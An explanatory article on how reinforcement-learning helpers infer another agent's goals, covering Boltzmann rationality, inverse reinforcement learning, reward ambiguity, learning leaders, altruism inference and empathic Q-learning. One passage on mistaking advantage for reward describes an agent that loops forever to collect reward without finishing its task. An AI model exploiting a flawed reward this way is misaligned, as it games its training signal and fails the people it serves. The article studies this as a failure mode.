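# Learning other agents' preferences from their choices in reinforcement learning

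## What it means to learn preferences from choices

Learning preferences from choices means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Psychologists and economists study how people do this. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A program faces it whenever it has to help another agent, either a person or another program, without being told that agent's goal.

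Take a room with a dividing wall, two doors and a single key. One agent, the leader, has a goal somewhere beyond the wall. A second agent, the helper, can fetch the key and open a door, but it cannot see where the goal is. The leader starts to walk, a little more toward the upper door than the lower one. The helper can open the upper door now or wait for another step or two. The room comes from *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), a short report on training such helpers. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same dilemma in a block-building task: a helper that infers the goal late has little time left to help, while one that commits early to a wrong guess can do expensive damage before it revises its belief. (Papers also call the leader the user, the principal or simply the human, and the helper the assistant or the follower.)

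### States, rewards and values

The room is a grid world, a simulated board of cells on which agents move one cell at a time. A *state* is a full description of the board at one moment: where both agents stand, which way they face, who has the key, which doors are open, and where the goal is. An *action* is something an agent can do in one step. The six actions in this room are move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up the key, open a door, and stay still. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action and represents the agent's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) presents the field's central idea as having the designer specify the desired outcome through the reward function and leave the behaviour to learning.

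An agent tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for the tenth action from now is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

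These definitions do not account for the fact that the helper cannot see the leader's goal, which is part of the state. A single observation of the leader in the middle of the room may be equally consistent with either door being the goal, so the helper often needs some memory of earlier steps.

Q-learning is one of the oldest ways to learn from reward. It keeps an estimate of Q(s,a) for every action in every state. After each step the agent knows the state it was in, the action it took, the reward r it received and the next state s′, and it corrects the old estimate a little:

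Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a small step size. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves randomly to keep exploring. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that the estimates converge to the optimal action values if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. In practice the number of visits is finite, and rewards are slow to affect the estimates for earlier actions. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last action, and the estimate for the action before it can't change until the agent takes that action again.

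Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the policy, usually a neural network. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) alternate between two stages. First, the agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than a learned value function predicted. Then several rounds of training on that batch make the good actions more likely and the bad ones less likely. Repeated training on one batch can change the policy far too much, so PPO uses clipping to remove the incentive for changes beyond a set range. At the usual setting of 0.2, if an action that had probability 0.30 turned out well, raising its probability above 0.36 doesn't improve the training objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best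 result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that clipping discourages large policy changes but doesn't prevent them.

### When reward is rare

Both algorithms learn only from rewards the agent has received. A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step, so random exploration seldom finds it. Suppose a task gives a reward only after one exact sequence of 10 actions, with six actions available at each step. An agent that acts at random completes the sequence with probability 1 in 6¹⁰, or about once in 60 million tries. A training run of one million steps contains 100,000 tries, so only about one run in 600 would reach the reward even once. Until the agent reaches it, Q-learning passes only zeros backwards, and the rewards give PPO no evidence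 that any action was better than another.

Most tasks are easier than this because many different sequences of actions lead to success, but the difficulty can still grow exponentially. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a chain of N states in which one wrong move ends the episode and only the last state carries a reward. A random agent choosing between two actions reaches the end with probability 2^−(N−1), so each extra state doubles the expected number of attempts. A mathematical analysis in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds that learning converges exponentially fast near the target but slows greatly far from it, where the reward signal is exponentially weak.

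Helpers are at a disadvantage because their reward also depends on what the leader does. A helper can fetch the key and open the correct door but still earn no reward if the leader happens to wander off.

### What an action reveals

To infer preferences from actions, a helper must assume something about how preferences produce actions. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it was the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get it. An observer therefore needs to consider the options she passed up as well as the one she took. The psychologists had participants rank 47 similar choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular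 item, and a model that runs a decision rule in reverse predicted the rankings well. Choosing one candy over four other single candies is strong evidence of liking that candy, but choosing a bag of four over a single candy is weak evidence of liking any particular one in the bag, since almost anyone would take the bag.

The decision rule that most of this literature assumes is the Boltzmann rule:

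P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The leader takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value, where β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, the leader acts uniformly at random. As β grows, it takes the best action more often, and in the limit it always does.

Suppose that, in the room with two doors, a step up is worth 2 more than a step down to a leader whose goal is behind the upper door, and the reverse is true for a goal behind the lower door. If these are the only two moves and β = 1, the leader steps the right way 88% of the time. By Bayes's rule, a helper that initially considers both doors equally likely and then sees one step up should put 88% on the upper door. If the helper instead assumes β = 5, the same step makes it more than 99.99% sure. But if the leader's real β is 0.5, the leader steps the wrong way 27% of the time, and each time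 this helper will be almost certain of the wrong door after seeing that one step.

That asymmetry holds beyond this example. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann rule by maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions consistent with a person doing well enough on average, by some standard, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so an observer who knows nothing else can use it without further assumptions about how the person chooses. But people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and the rule may not fit the systematic ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the rule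 cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, no amount of behaviour will be enough to recover the correct reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that other plausible models of noisy choice exist, including one popular in marketing research, in which people maximize utilities that shift randomly from one occasion to the next.

Preferences are even harder to infer when the leader is still learning. A novice may head confidently for the wrong door because it is wrong about where the door leads, and a helper that ignores this will misread the mistake as a preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) handles this by replacing the true Q in the rule with the leader's current estimate of Q.

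### Three routes to helping

The most literal approach is to infer a reward function from the leader's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then act on it. An assistance game combines inferring and helping in a two-player game where both players share a reward function that only the leader knows at the start. This gives the helper an explicit estimate of the goal, which it can plan with and a person can inspect. The weak point is the model of the leader. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists the usual difficulties: people act against their own stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change their minds, and a helper that optimizes a slightly wrong reward can do real harm. Computation also limits the approach. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied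 a repeated game in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They gave efficient algorithms that approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best joint performance, and proved that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable.

A designer can instead train the helper end to end. The helper plays many episodes alongside a leader, receives reward when the leader does well, and learns to use whatever cues in the leader's movements are useful. The designer doesn't have to write down a model of the leader, and nothing in the network has to correspond to "the goal is behind the upper door". However, the helper depends on its training data. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which makes a similar distinction between explicit inference and help at the level of single actions, warns that helpers of the second kind may struggle with tasks and behaviour they never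 met in training.

A helper can also assist a leader without inferring its goal, by protecting the leader's ability to reach many goals. The helper might earn reward for the number of different future states the leader can reach (the options measure), or for how much the leader's actions determine the leader's future (empowerment). *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes this approach, and its method requires only that the environment contain some notion of the human's actions. However, showing that the leader benefits still requires assumptions about goals. The paper's proof that empowerment supports reward assumes a Boltzmann-rational human and goals spread evenly over all states. A leader who wants one particular thing may gain little from being able to reach many other states.

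### The claimed advantages

The basic case for learning preferences from choices is that preferences are hard to write down. *ColorGrid* (2025), which introduces a grid world where the leader's goal keeps changing, gives the examples of surgery with complications and elder care, where nobody has time to describe each new goal to an assistant. Whether watching someone's actions is a good enough substitute for a description is a separate, empirical question.

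A more ambitious claim is that uncertainty makes a helper safer. A helper that is unsure of the goal has a reason to keep watching and to defer, while a confident one may impose its guess. *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* proposes changing the leader's goal at random during training so that the helper never becomes too sure, and argues that the benefit should follow in theory. In the assistance games of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot that loses confidence in its reading of the human typically chooses not to act, which is a kind of deference but gives the human no help. The argument also doesn't cover a helper that is both confident and wrong, like the one above that assumed β = 5.

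The remaining claim concerns sparse reward. Some substitute signals are denser than the true reward. The options measure, for instance, has a value at every step, even before any agent reaches a goal. Designers can also add hints to the true reward. In one variant of *ColorGrid*, blocks give off a small positive or negative reward that grows as an agent approaches. The agent may then learn to pursue the hint instead of the true objective. To address this risk, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) trained separate policies on different added rewards, under a top-level policy that chooses among them based only on the true objective.

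### What the helper gets in training and in use

The statement that a helper "does not know the goal" can mean that the goal is missing only from its input, or that it is missing from its training signal too. In the two-door experiment, the designers mask the goal out of the picture the helper sees, but during training they reward the helper according to the leader's distance from that goal, so the reward carries information about it. *ColorGrid* is similar. The helper's input has zeros where the leader's input has the goal colour, but its training reward is +1 for a block of the right colour and −1 for any other. By default, the helper is also trained with an auxiliary prediction loss, which scores its guesses of the goal colour against the correct answer.

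Training a helper on the leader's true reward is easy in a simulator, because the programmer sets the goal and can always look it up. With people, the true reward is the unknown that the helper is supposed to learn. Success in such an experiment is therefore evidence that a helper can learn to infer a leader's goal after training with the true reward, but much weaker evidence that it could learn from choices alone. A helper that trains on the options measure or on empowerment does not use the leader's reward even in training, which puts it at a disadvantage in any direct comparison with one that does.

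Papers do not always make these differences obvious, and four questions help to bring them out:

- What does the helper observe, and does that differ between training and use?
- What reward trains it: the leader's true reward, an inferred one or a substitute?
- What does it assume about the other agent, for example that the leader is Boltzmann-rational or that its goal stays fixed?
- How do the researchers measure success? A helper can guess the goal correctly and still get in the way, so accuracy of inference and benefit to the leader need separate measurements.

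## Inferring a reward function from observed actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is less direct than copying the leader, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists several situations where a reward function is more useful: when the learner has to outperform the person, when it has to act in a new environment, and when people need to understand what it is doing. In the two-door room, knowing that the leader wants to get behind the upper door is still useful after someone moves the key, but a copy of the leader's path is not.

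Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in 2000. Their approach, which Pieter Abbeel and Ng extended in 2004, picked the reward function under which the observed policy beat other policies by the widest margin. This suits an agent that behaves optimally, but people seldom do. In 2006 Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich allowed other policies to do slightly better than the observed one.

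Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir turned the problem into Bayesian inference in 2007. Their version starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function and updates it on the observed actions:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁|s₁) × π_R(a₂|s₂) × … × π_R(aₙ|sₙ)

Here π_R(a|s) is the probability that a leader with reward function R takes action a in state s, usually given by the Boltzmann rule. The result is a probability for each candidate reward function, so it also shows how much uncertainty remains.

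Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy version in 2008. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it has mostly replaced the margin methods. It also assumes noisy choice, but it usually returns a single best-fitting reward function. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from a later form, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. The fitted weights produce a policy whose average features match the leader's. For example, if the leader breaks no vases and spends a third of its time on the carpet, an agent following the fitted policy does the same on average.

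In all these versions, the helper observes the leader's states and actions and is not trained on any reward at this stage. An algorithm fits a reward function to the data, and the helper can then use that function to plan or train. The algorithm assumes that the leader chooses optimally in the 2000 version and noisily optimally in later ones. In simulations, researchers measure success by comparing the inferred reward function with the true one, or by training a policy on the inferred function and measuring how much true reward the policy earns. They need another standard when the leader is a person.

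### A corridor with two goals

Suppose the leader stands in a corridor with a possible goal at each end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the leader stops when it reaches its goal. If it is d steps away and steps toward the goal, its total reward will be −d. If it steps away, it will then have d + 1 steps left, for a total reward of −(d + 2). A step toward the goal is therefore always worth 2 more than a step away.

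Under the Boltzmann rule, each step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the left goal by e^(2β), and each step to the right divides them by the same factor. With β = 1 the factor is about 7.4, so a helper that starts with even odds assigns the left goal a probability of 88% after one step left, as in the two-door room, and 98% after two. With β = 0.1 the factor is 1.22, and two steps left raise the probability to 60%. Reaching 98% then takes 20 more steps left than right, so in a short corridor the leader may arrive before the helper reaches that probability.

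Only the difference between the two counts matters. Five steps left and three steps right are exactly as informative as two steps left.

### Many reward functions for one behaviour

However long the helper watches the leader in the corridor, it can't learn β and the scale of the leader's rewards separately. The Boltzmann rule multiplies β by the action values, and only the product affects behaviour. A leader with a penalty of 10 per step and β = 0.1 walks exactly like one with a penalty of 1 per step and β = 1, so the helper can't tell a careless leader with a lot at stake from a careful one with little at stake.

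The leader's steps don't determine the reward for each move either. *Potential-based shaping* assigns any number φ(s) to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the leader's preferences among its actions stay the same. For example, a leader who wants the left goal and does not discount might get a reward of −1 for every step. If φ is minus the distance to that goal, shaping adds 1 to the reward for a step left and subtracts 1 from the reward for a step right. The rewards become 0 and −2, but the leader behaves the same way.

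If the corridor were a ring, the leader penalized 1 for each step would take the shorter way round to its goal, while the leader penalized only for steps right would always go left, even when that way is longer. A helper can therefore reduce this ambiguity by watching the leader in environments with different layouts.

Armstrong and Mindermann identified another ambiguity, which observing behaviour in more environments does not necessarily remove. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a *planner* p, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R), and with a suitable planner any reward function can produce any behaviour. A leader that always walks left may want the left goal and plan well. It may instead want to avoid the left goal for as long as possible but always choose the worst action for doing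 so, or it may want nothing and walk left by habit. In the Boltzmann rule, reversing the signs of β and of every action value leaves the behaviour unchanged. Taking β to be positive therefore assumes that people mostly act for their goals rather than against them, which observing their actions cannot establish.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. They proved that reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to the program, and that one of the shortest explanations is that the leader earns 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, which requires little more than a description of the behaviour. Both proofs assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. They also argued informally that a realistic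 account of someone's preferences and biases is probably longer, since it has to specify how strongly each bias applies and when. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

This rules out inference without any assumptions about the leader, which no working method attempts. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, and that a machine will need some of them too. They call these *normative assumptions*. Different methods use different ones; EMOTE, for example, interprets the other agent by analogy with the learner's own values. The harder question is whether realistic assumptions rule out enough reward functions to be useful.

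### Leaders with biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds two common human failings into its model of the observed agent, false beliefs (such as thinking that a closed shop is open) and inconsistency over time. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. The model reproduces this by dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. An agent that foresees that it will change its mind is called *sophisticated*, and one that doesn't is called *naive*.

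The agents walk through a small grid-world town to get lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A model without these biases explains both walks poorly. If Alice had simply wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same chain, and the model can explain Beth's detour only as noise. A model that includes the biases estimates the agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise level together with whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and values the café only somewhat more than the doughnut.

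No one could check these inferences against a real diner's preferences, so the researchers compared them with the judgments of people who saw the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations and gave temptation the highest rating for both Alice and Beth. But they had already seen two outings suggesting a preference for the café, and they knew that the agent had accurate information. In the second experiment, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. Both they and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.

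The third experiment is the most direct test of whether biases change the inferred preference. The agent ate doughnuts on two of three outings and took the long route to the café on the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, while the model that includes it gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. Of 50 people asked which the agent preferred, 54% chose the café. This is weak support, because the reported 95% margin of 7 points includes an even split, and the usual margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14 points.

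Realistic assumptions therefore rule out some explanations of a leader's behavior. The model excludes a leader who systematically picks its worst option, and it gives sensible explanations for walks that would otherwise look like noise. But a single walk usually fits several explanations, and agreement with human judges is a poor guide to which is correct if the judges make the same mistakes as the model. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

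### When the algorithm learns advantage instead of reward

A helper that makes a wrong assumption about how people choose can infer something other than the leader's reward function. This can also happen when a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The usual model assumes that the choice depends on the total reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge by *regret*, which is how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour.

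If a leader in the corridor has its goal on the left, a clip of two steps left and a clip of two steps right both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent between them. The steps right also take the leader farther from its goal, so that clip has a regret of 4 and the other has none. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the steps left 98% of the time. When Knox and colleagues collected real preferences between clips from a grid world, the regret model predicted them better than the usual model did. But the regret model assumes that people can recognize good behaviour, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

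*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. The algorithm then learns the *optimal advantage* of each action, which is the action's value minus the value of the best action available. In the corridor, this is 0 for a step left and −2 for a step right, the same function that shaping produced earlier. If the estimate is perfect, an agent that treats it as reward still learns the right behaviour.

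This mistake can help when the reward is sparse. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the left goal and zero otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that starts ten steps away and trains on the true reward gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal. If it trains on the advantage instead, it gets feedback on its first step, 0 for going left and about −0.07 for going right. It can learn from that one step because the person who compared the clips already knew where the goal was. Across 100 simulated tasks, Q-learning needed less experience with the estimated advantage than with the true reward, and less still with the exact advantage.

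The estimate can be wrong by a constant added to every action's score, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal. If the estimates in the corridor are all 1.5 too high, a step left earns 1.5 and a step right earns −0.5. Walking back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, so the agent can collect reward forever by never entering the goal. If the estimates are too low, the agent tries to end the task as soon as possible, even when it should continue.

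Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs, comparing agents that trained on the estimated advantage with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which would do better from the largest total the agent could get by going round a loop and whether the best policy finishes the task. A bias against finishing matters a great deal when the reward is sparse, because the task may give reward only on completion, and an agent that avoids completion gets none.

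Adding clips that continue past the end of the task with zero reward partly corrected the constant. Knox and colleagues prefer to skip the extra training and take the action with the highest estimated advantage. But that action may be wrong if the environment changes. An agent using advantages learned in the straight corridor would still go left in the ring, even when the goal is closer on the right.

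### Leaders who are still learning

The methods so far assume that the leader's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, proves what an observer can and cannot infer when the leader is still learning. The observer sees the leader's states and actions but not the leader's rewards, and revises its estimate at every step.

The paper studies two kinds of leader. For a *no-regret learner*, the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. For instance, if the total shortfall after T steps is √T, it is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. The definition does not specify how the learner explores or which mistakes it makes. A *Boltzmann-rational learner* chooses actions based on its current value estimates, which approach the true values.

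There are three measures of the observer's error. *Best-response distance* is the reward an agent would lose by choosing the action that looks best under the observer's estimate. The second is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the choice probabilities that the Boltzmann rule gives under the estimate and under the truth. The third and strictest is the largest error in the estimated reward or value of any action. A guarantee means that the total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average error goes to zero.

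| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Guarantee | Open (conjectured) |
| KL divergence between choice probabilities | Impossible | Open (conjectured) |
| Largest error for any action | Impossible | Guarantee |

These results hold both for a single repeated choice and for a leader who moves through many states.

The guarantee for no-regret learners comes from a simple strategy in which the observer assumes that the leader's last action is the best one. The leader's choices lose little on average, so copying them loses little too.

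The impossibility proof uses a leader that picks the first action every time. This leader has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and it also has no regret if all actions are equally good. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, and no estimate can be close to both reward functions. So however long the observer watches, its average error in at least one case stays above a fixed amount.

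A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more because it keeps making mistakes, and it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An observer who knows β can recover the difference in value between two actions by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies and dividing by β. If β = 1 and the agent goes left 88% of the time and right 12%, the difference is about 2. The method works badly when the agent chooses too well, because the bound on the error gets looser as the agent's rarest action gets rarer. At β = 5, an action worth 2 less than the alternative comes up about once in 22,000 choices, so the observer may wait a long time to see it.

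How much this matters depends on the helper's task. If the environment stays the same, the helper may only need to know the leader's best action. But if the upper door jams, the helper needs to know what the leader would want instead, and a no-regret leader's actions may never have shown that.

An earlier study, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), was more optimistic. It found in simulations that a leader who is still learning can reveal more than one who already knows what to do. The paper gives the example of an agent with two buttons, each of which delivers an apple or a banana at random, with equal probability. An agent that knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so its choices reveal nothing about its taste in fruit. But if a learner presses a button, gets an apple and then becomes more likely to press the same button again,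 it probably likes apples.

The same effect can resolve the shaping ambiguity. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four candidate reward functions that all lead an experienced agent to behave the same way. The observer learned nothing from watching an experienced agent, but it became almost certain of the true reward function over 500 episodes of watching a learner at β = 5.

The advantage depends on the setting. In a 5 × 5 grid world with 25 candidate reward functions, the learner was more informative at β = 2, but the experienced agent was more informative at β = 10. The observer also needs to know whether it is watching a learner or an experienced agent. When it mistook one for the other, the probability it gave the true reward function barely rose above the initial 4%, even after 181 episodes. Getting only the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. For one learner,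 the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings.

The two papers are compatible. Giles and Chan's observer has a specific model of how the leader learns, so it can work out how the leader's behaviour would have changed after each experience under each candidate reward function. The 2026 impossibility results assume only that the leader has no regret, which is not enough to interpret changes in its behaviour. A helper working with real people would fall between these cases because it would have a rough idea of how people learn. Neither paper tested that case.

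### Separating self-interest from altruism

A leader's actions may also reflect what it wants for others. If it steps away from a doorway, it may want to be somewhere else, or it may be letting a colleague through. A helper that mistakes this courtesy for a wish to be elsewhere will misjudge what the leader wants when the leader is alone.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this with a single number per agent. Each agent i has its own reward rᵢ and an altruism level λᵢ, and it acts to maximize

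Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' own rewards)

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish. At λ = 1 it weighs the others' average reward as heavily as its own, and at λ = −1 it gives the same weight to making them worse off.

Watching one group is generally not enough to separate the two parts. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if the observer watches each agent in two sufficiently different groups, it can recover every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. Suppose the observer overestimates how much the leader cares about others. It could still explain the leader's behaviour in one group by adjusting its estimate of the leader's own reward. But the adjustment needed depends on who else is in the group, so one that explains the leader's behaviour beside one colleague will not explain it beside another. For games with n players, n + 1 agents in three different groups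 can be enough.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agents know each other's rewards, each is equally altruistic toward everyone, and each responds to the others in a Boltzmann-rational way with a known β. It's also hard to verify in practice that two groups differ enough. The researchers therefore developed a Bayesian method that doesn't require a known β. It first estimates the agents' policies, then looks for rewards under which those policies are close to optimal.

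In random three-player games with 512 states, this method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. A second method, which assumes that the agents follow the Boltzmann-rational equilibrium, had an error of only 0.059 with one group, but its assumption was exactly true of the simulated agents. The second method was less reliable in four-player games.

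A second experiment, in a simulated kitchen, tested how well a helper could use the inferred rewards. The observer watched three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. A new AI partner then replaced one chef and used the inferred rewards to help the other. The partner's altruism could be set to any level. With data from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. The average difference was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the observer had watched a single pair. With an existing method that also saw only one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not improve the chef's results and sometimes made them worse, which suggests that a well-meaning helper can do harm if it is wrong about what the other agent wants. All the agents were simulated, and the environments were small enough not to need neural networks.

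### Preferences in the state of a room

With all these methods, the helper can learn only after the leader acts or chooses. Shah and colleagues showed that it can learn something earlier, from the state of the room when it arrives. If Alice has been walking around a room and a fragile vase is still standing in the middle, she has probably been taking care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives the similar example of a carpet with no footprints, which people have probably avoided walking on.

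The robot observes a single state of the room. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm uses a Boltzmann-rational model to compute the probability of every path Alice could have taken, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in the observed state. It chooses the reward function that makes this state most likely and adds it to the reward for the task Alice explicitly set. Shah and colleagues measured success by how much true reward the robot earned when using the combined reward function.

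They tested it on six tasks in small simulated environments, and it succeeded in five. Told only to go to a purple door, the robot walked around a vase that nobody had mentioned. In another task, it had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and began to harvest apples. In a third, a battery was missing and a toy train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the remaining battery when the train needed it. The robot also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting to use up batteries would explain the scene almost as well as wanting to keep the train running.

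The failure involved a vase that was far from any route Alice would have taken. Since she would never have broken it anyway, its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. Two simpler methods, one penalizing changes to the room and the other penalizing the loss of reachable states, avoided this vase. But neither harvested the apples, and neither delivered the battery when the stated task didn't include keeping the train running. The failure also depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. If the robot had considered every starting point possible, some of her possible paths would have gone through the vase, and its survival would have been evidence that she cared about it.

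The method needs a complete model of how the environment works and a hand-written list of features that Alice might care about. It also sums over every possible past, which is practical only in very small environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced this step with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In simulated robot-control tasks, the algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state sampled from a policy that had already mastered it.

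## Reading another agent through one's own values

A helper that infers a leader's reward function needs some assumption about how the leader chooses. Alternatively, a helper can assume that the leader's values resemble its own and ask what it would want in the leader's place. People do something similar when they feel afraid watching someone on a tightrope. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) writes this assumption as an equation, in which the helper's reward function, applied from the leader's position, approximately equals the leader's. If the equation holds, the helper doesn't have to search through candidate reward functions, because the one it learned from its own experience is already close to the leader's.

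In most experiments with this idea, the helper has its own task and should also take into account the interests of another agent, the leader.

### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, added the idea to a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the action values. Their Empathic DQN has two networks. The first, Q, learns only from the helper's own reward. The second, Q_emp, chooses the helper's actions. Each step of training goes as follows:

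1. The helper takes the action with the highest Q_emp, or occasionally a random one.
2. It receives its own reward r, observes the next state s′, and updates Q in the usual way.
3. The program constructs a swapped state s*, which is s′ with the helper and the leader in each other's positions.
4. The program looks up the value of the best action in s* according to Q, and uses it as an estimate of how well off the leader is.
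5. It moves Q_emp toward a weighted average of the helper's value and the leader's estimated value:

w [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ] + (1 − w) γ max Q(s*,a′)

The weight w measures how selfish the helper is. At w = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as w approaches 0 the helper gives weight only to its estimate of the leader's reward.

In the first test, a robot shares a grid world with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps operating, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, but if the cat is harmed, it only leaves the grid. The robot gets no penalty for harming the cat, but it learns from its own accidents that being below a cat is dangerous. When the robot stands above the cat, the swapped state puts the robot below the cat, so Q gives that state a low value.

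Suppose the robot's next state is worth 10 to it whatever it does, but the swapped state is worth 10 if the cat is safe and 4 if the cat is in danger. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the target for Q_emp is 9.5 when the cat is safe and 6.8 when it isn't. With w = 1 it is 10 in both cases, so the robot has no reason to keep away from the cat.

Over five runs of each setting, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time, because a robot that gets rid of the cat removes the only danger in the room. They still eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

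In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human can both collect from a set of nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4, while a split of five and four is worth 7.4 in total. Bussmann and colleagues measured how equally the two shared the rewards and found that equality was highest at w = 0.5. At w = 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at w = 0.25 it collected fewer than the human did.

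Empathic DQN uses only the leader's position and does not learn from its choices. The cat and the human moved at random, so their actions gave no information about what they wanted. The designers also gave the human the same reward for batteries as the robot, as the method assumes. The tests therefore show that a helper can act on correct assumptions about the leader, but not that it can find out what a leader wants. The swapped state also came from hand-written code, even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view.

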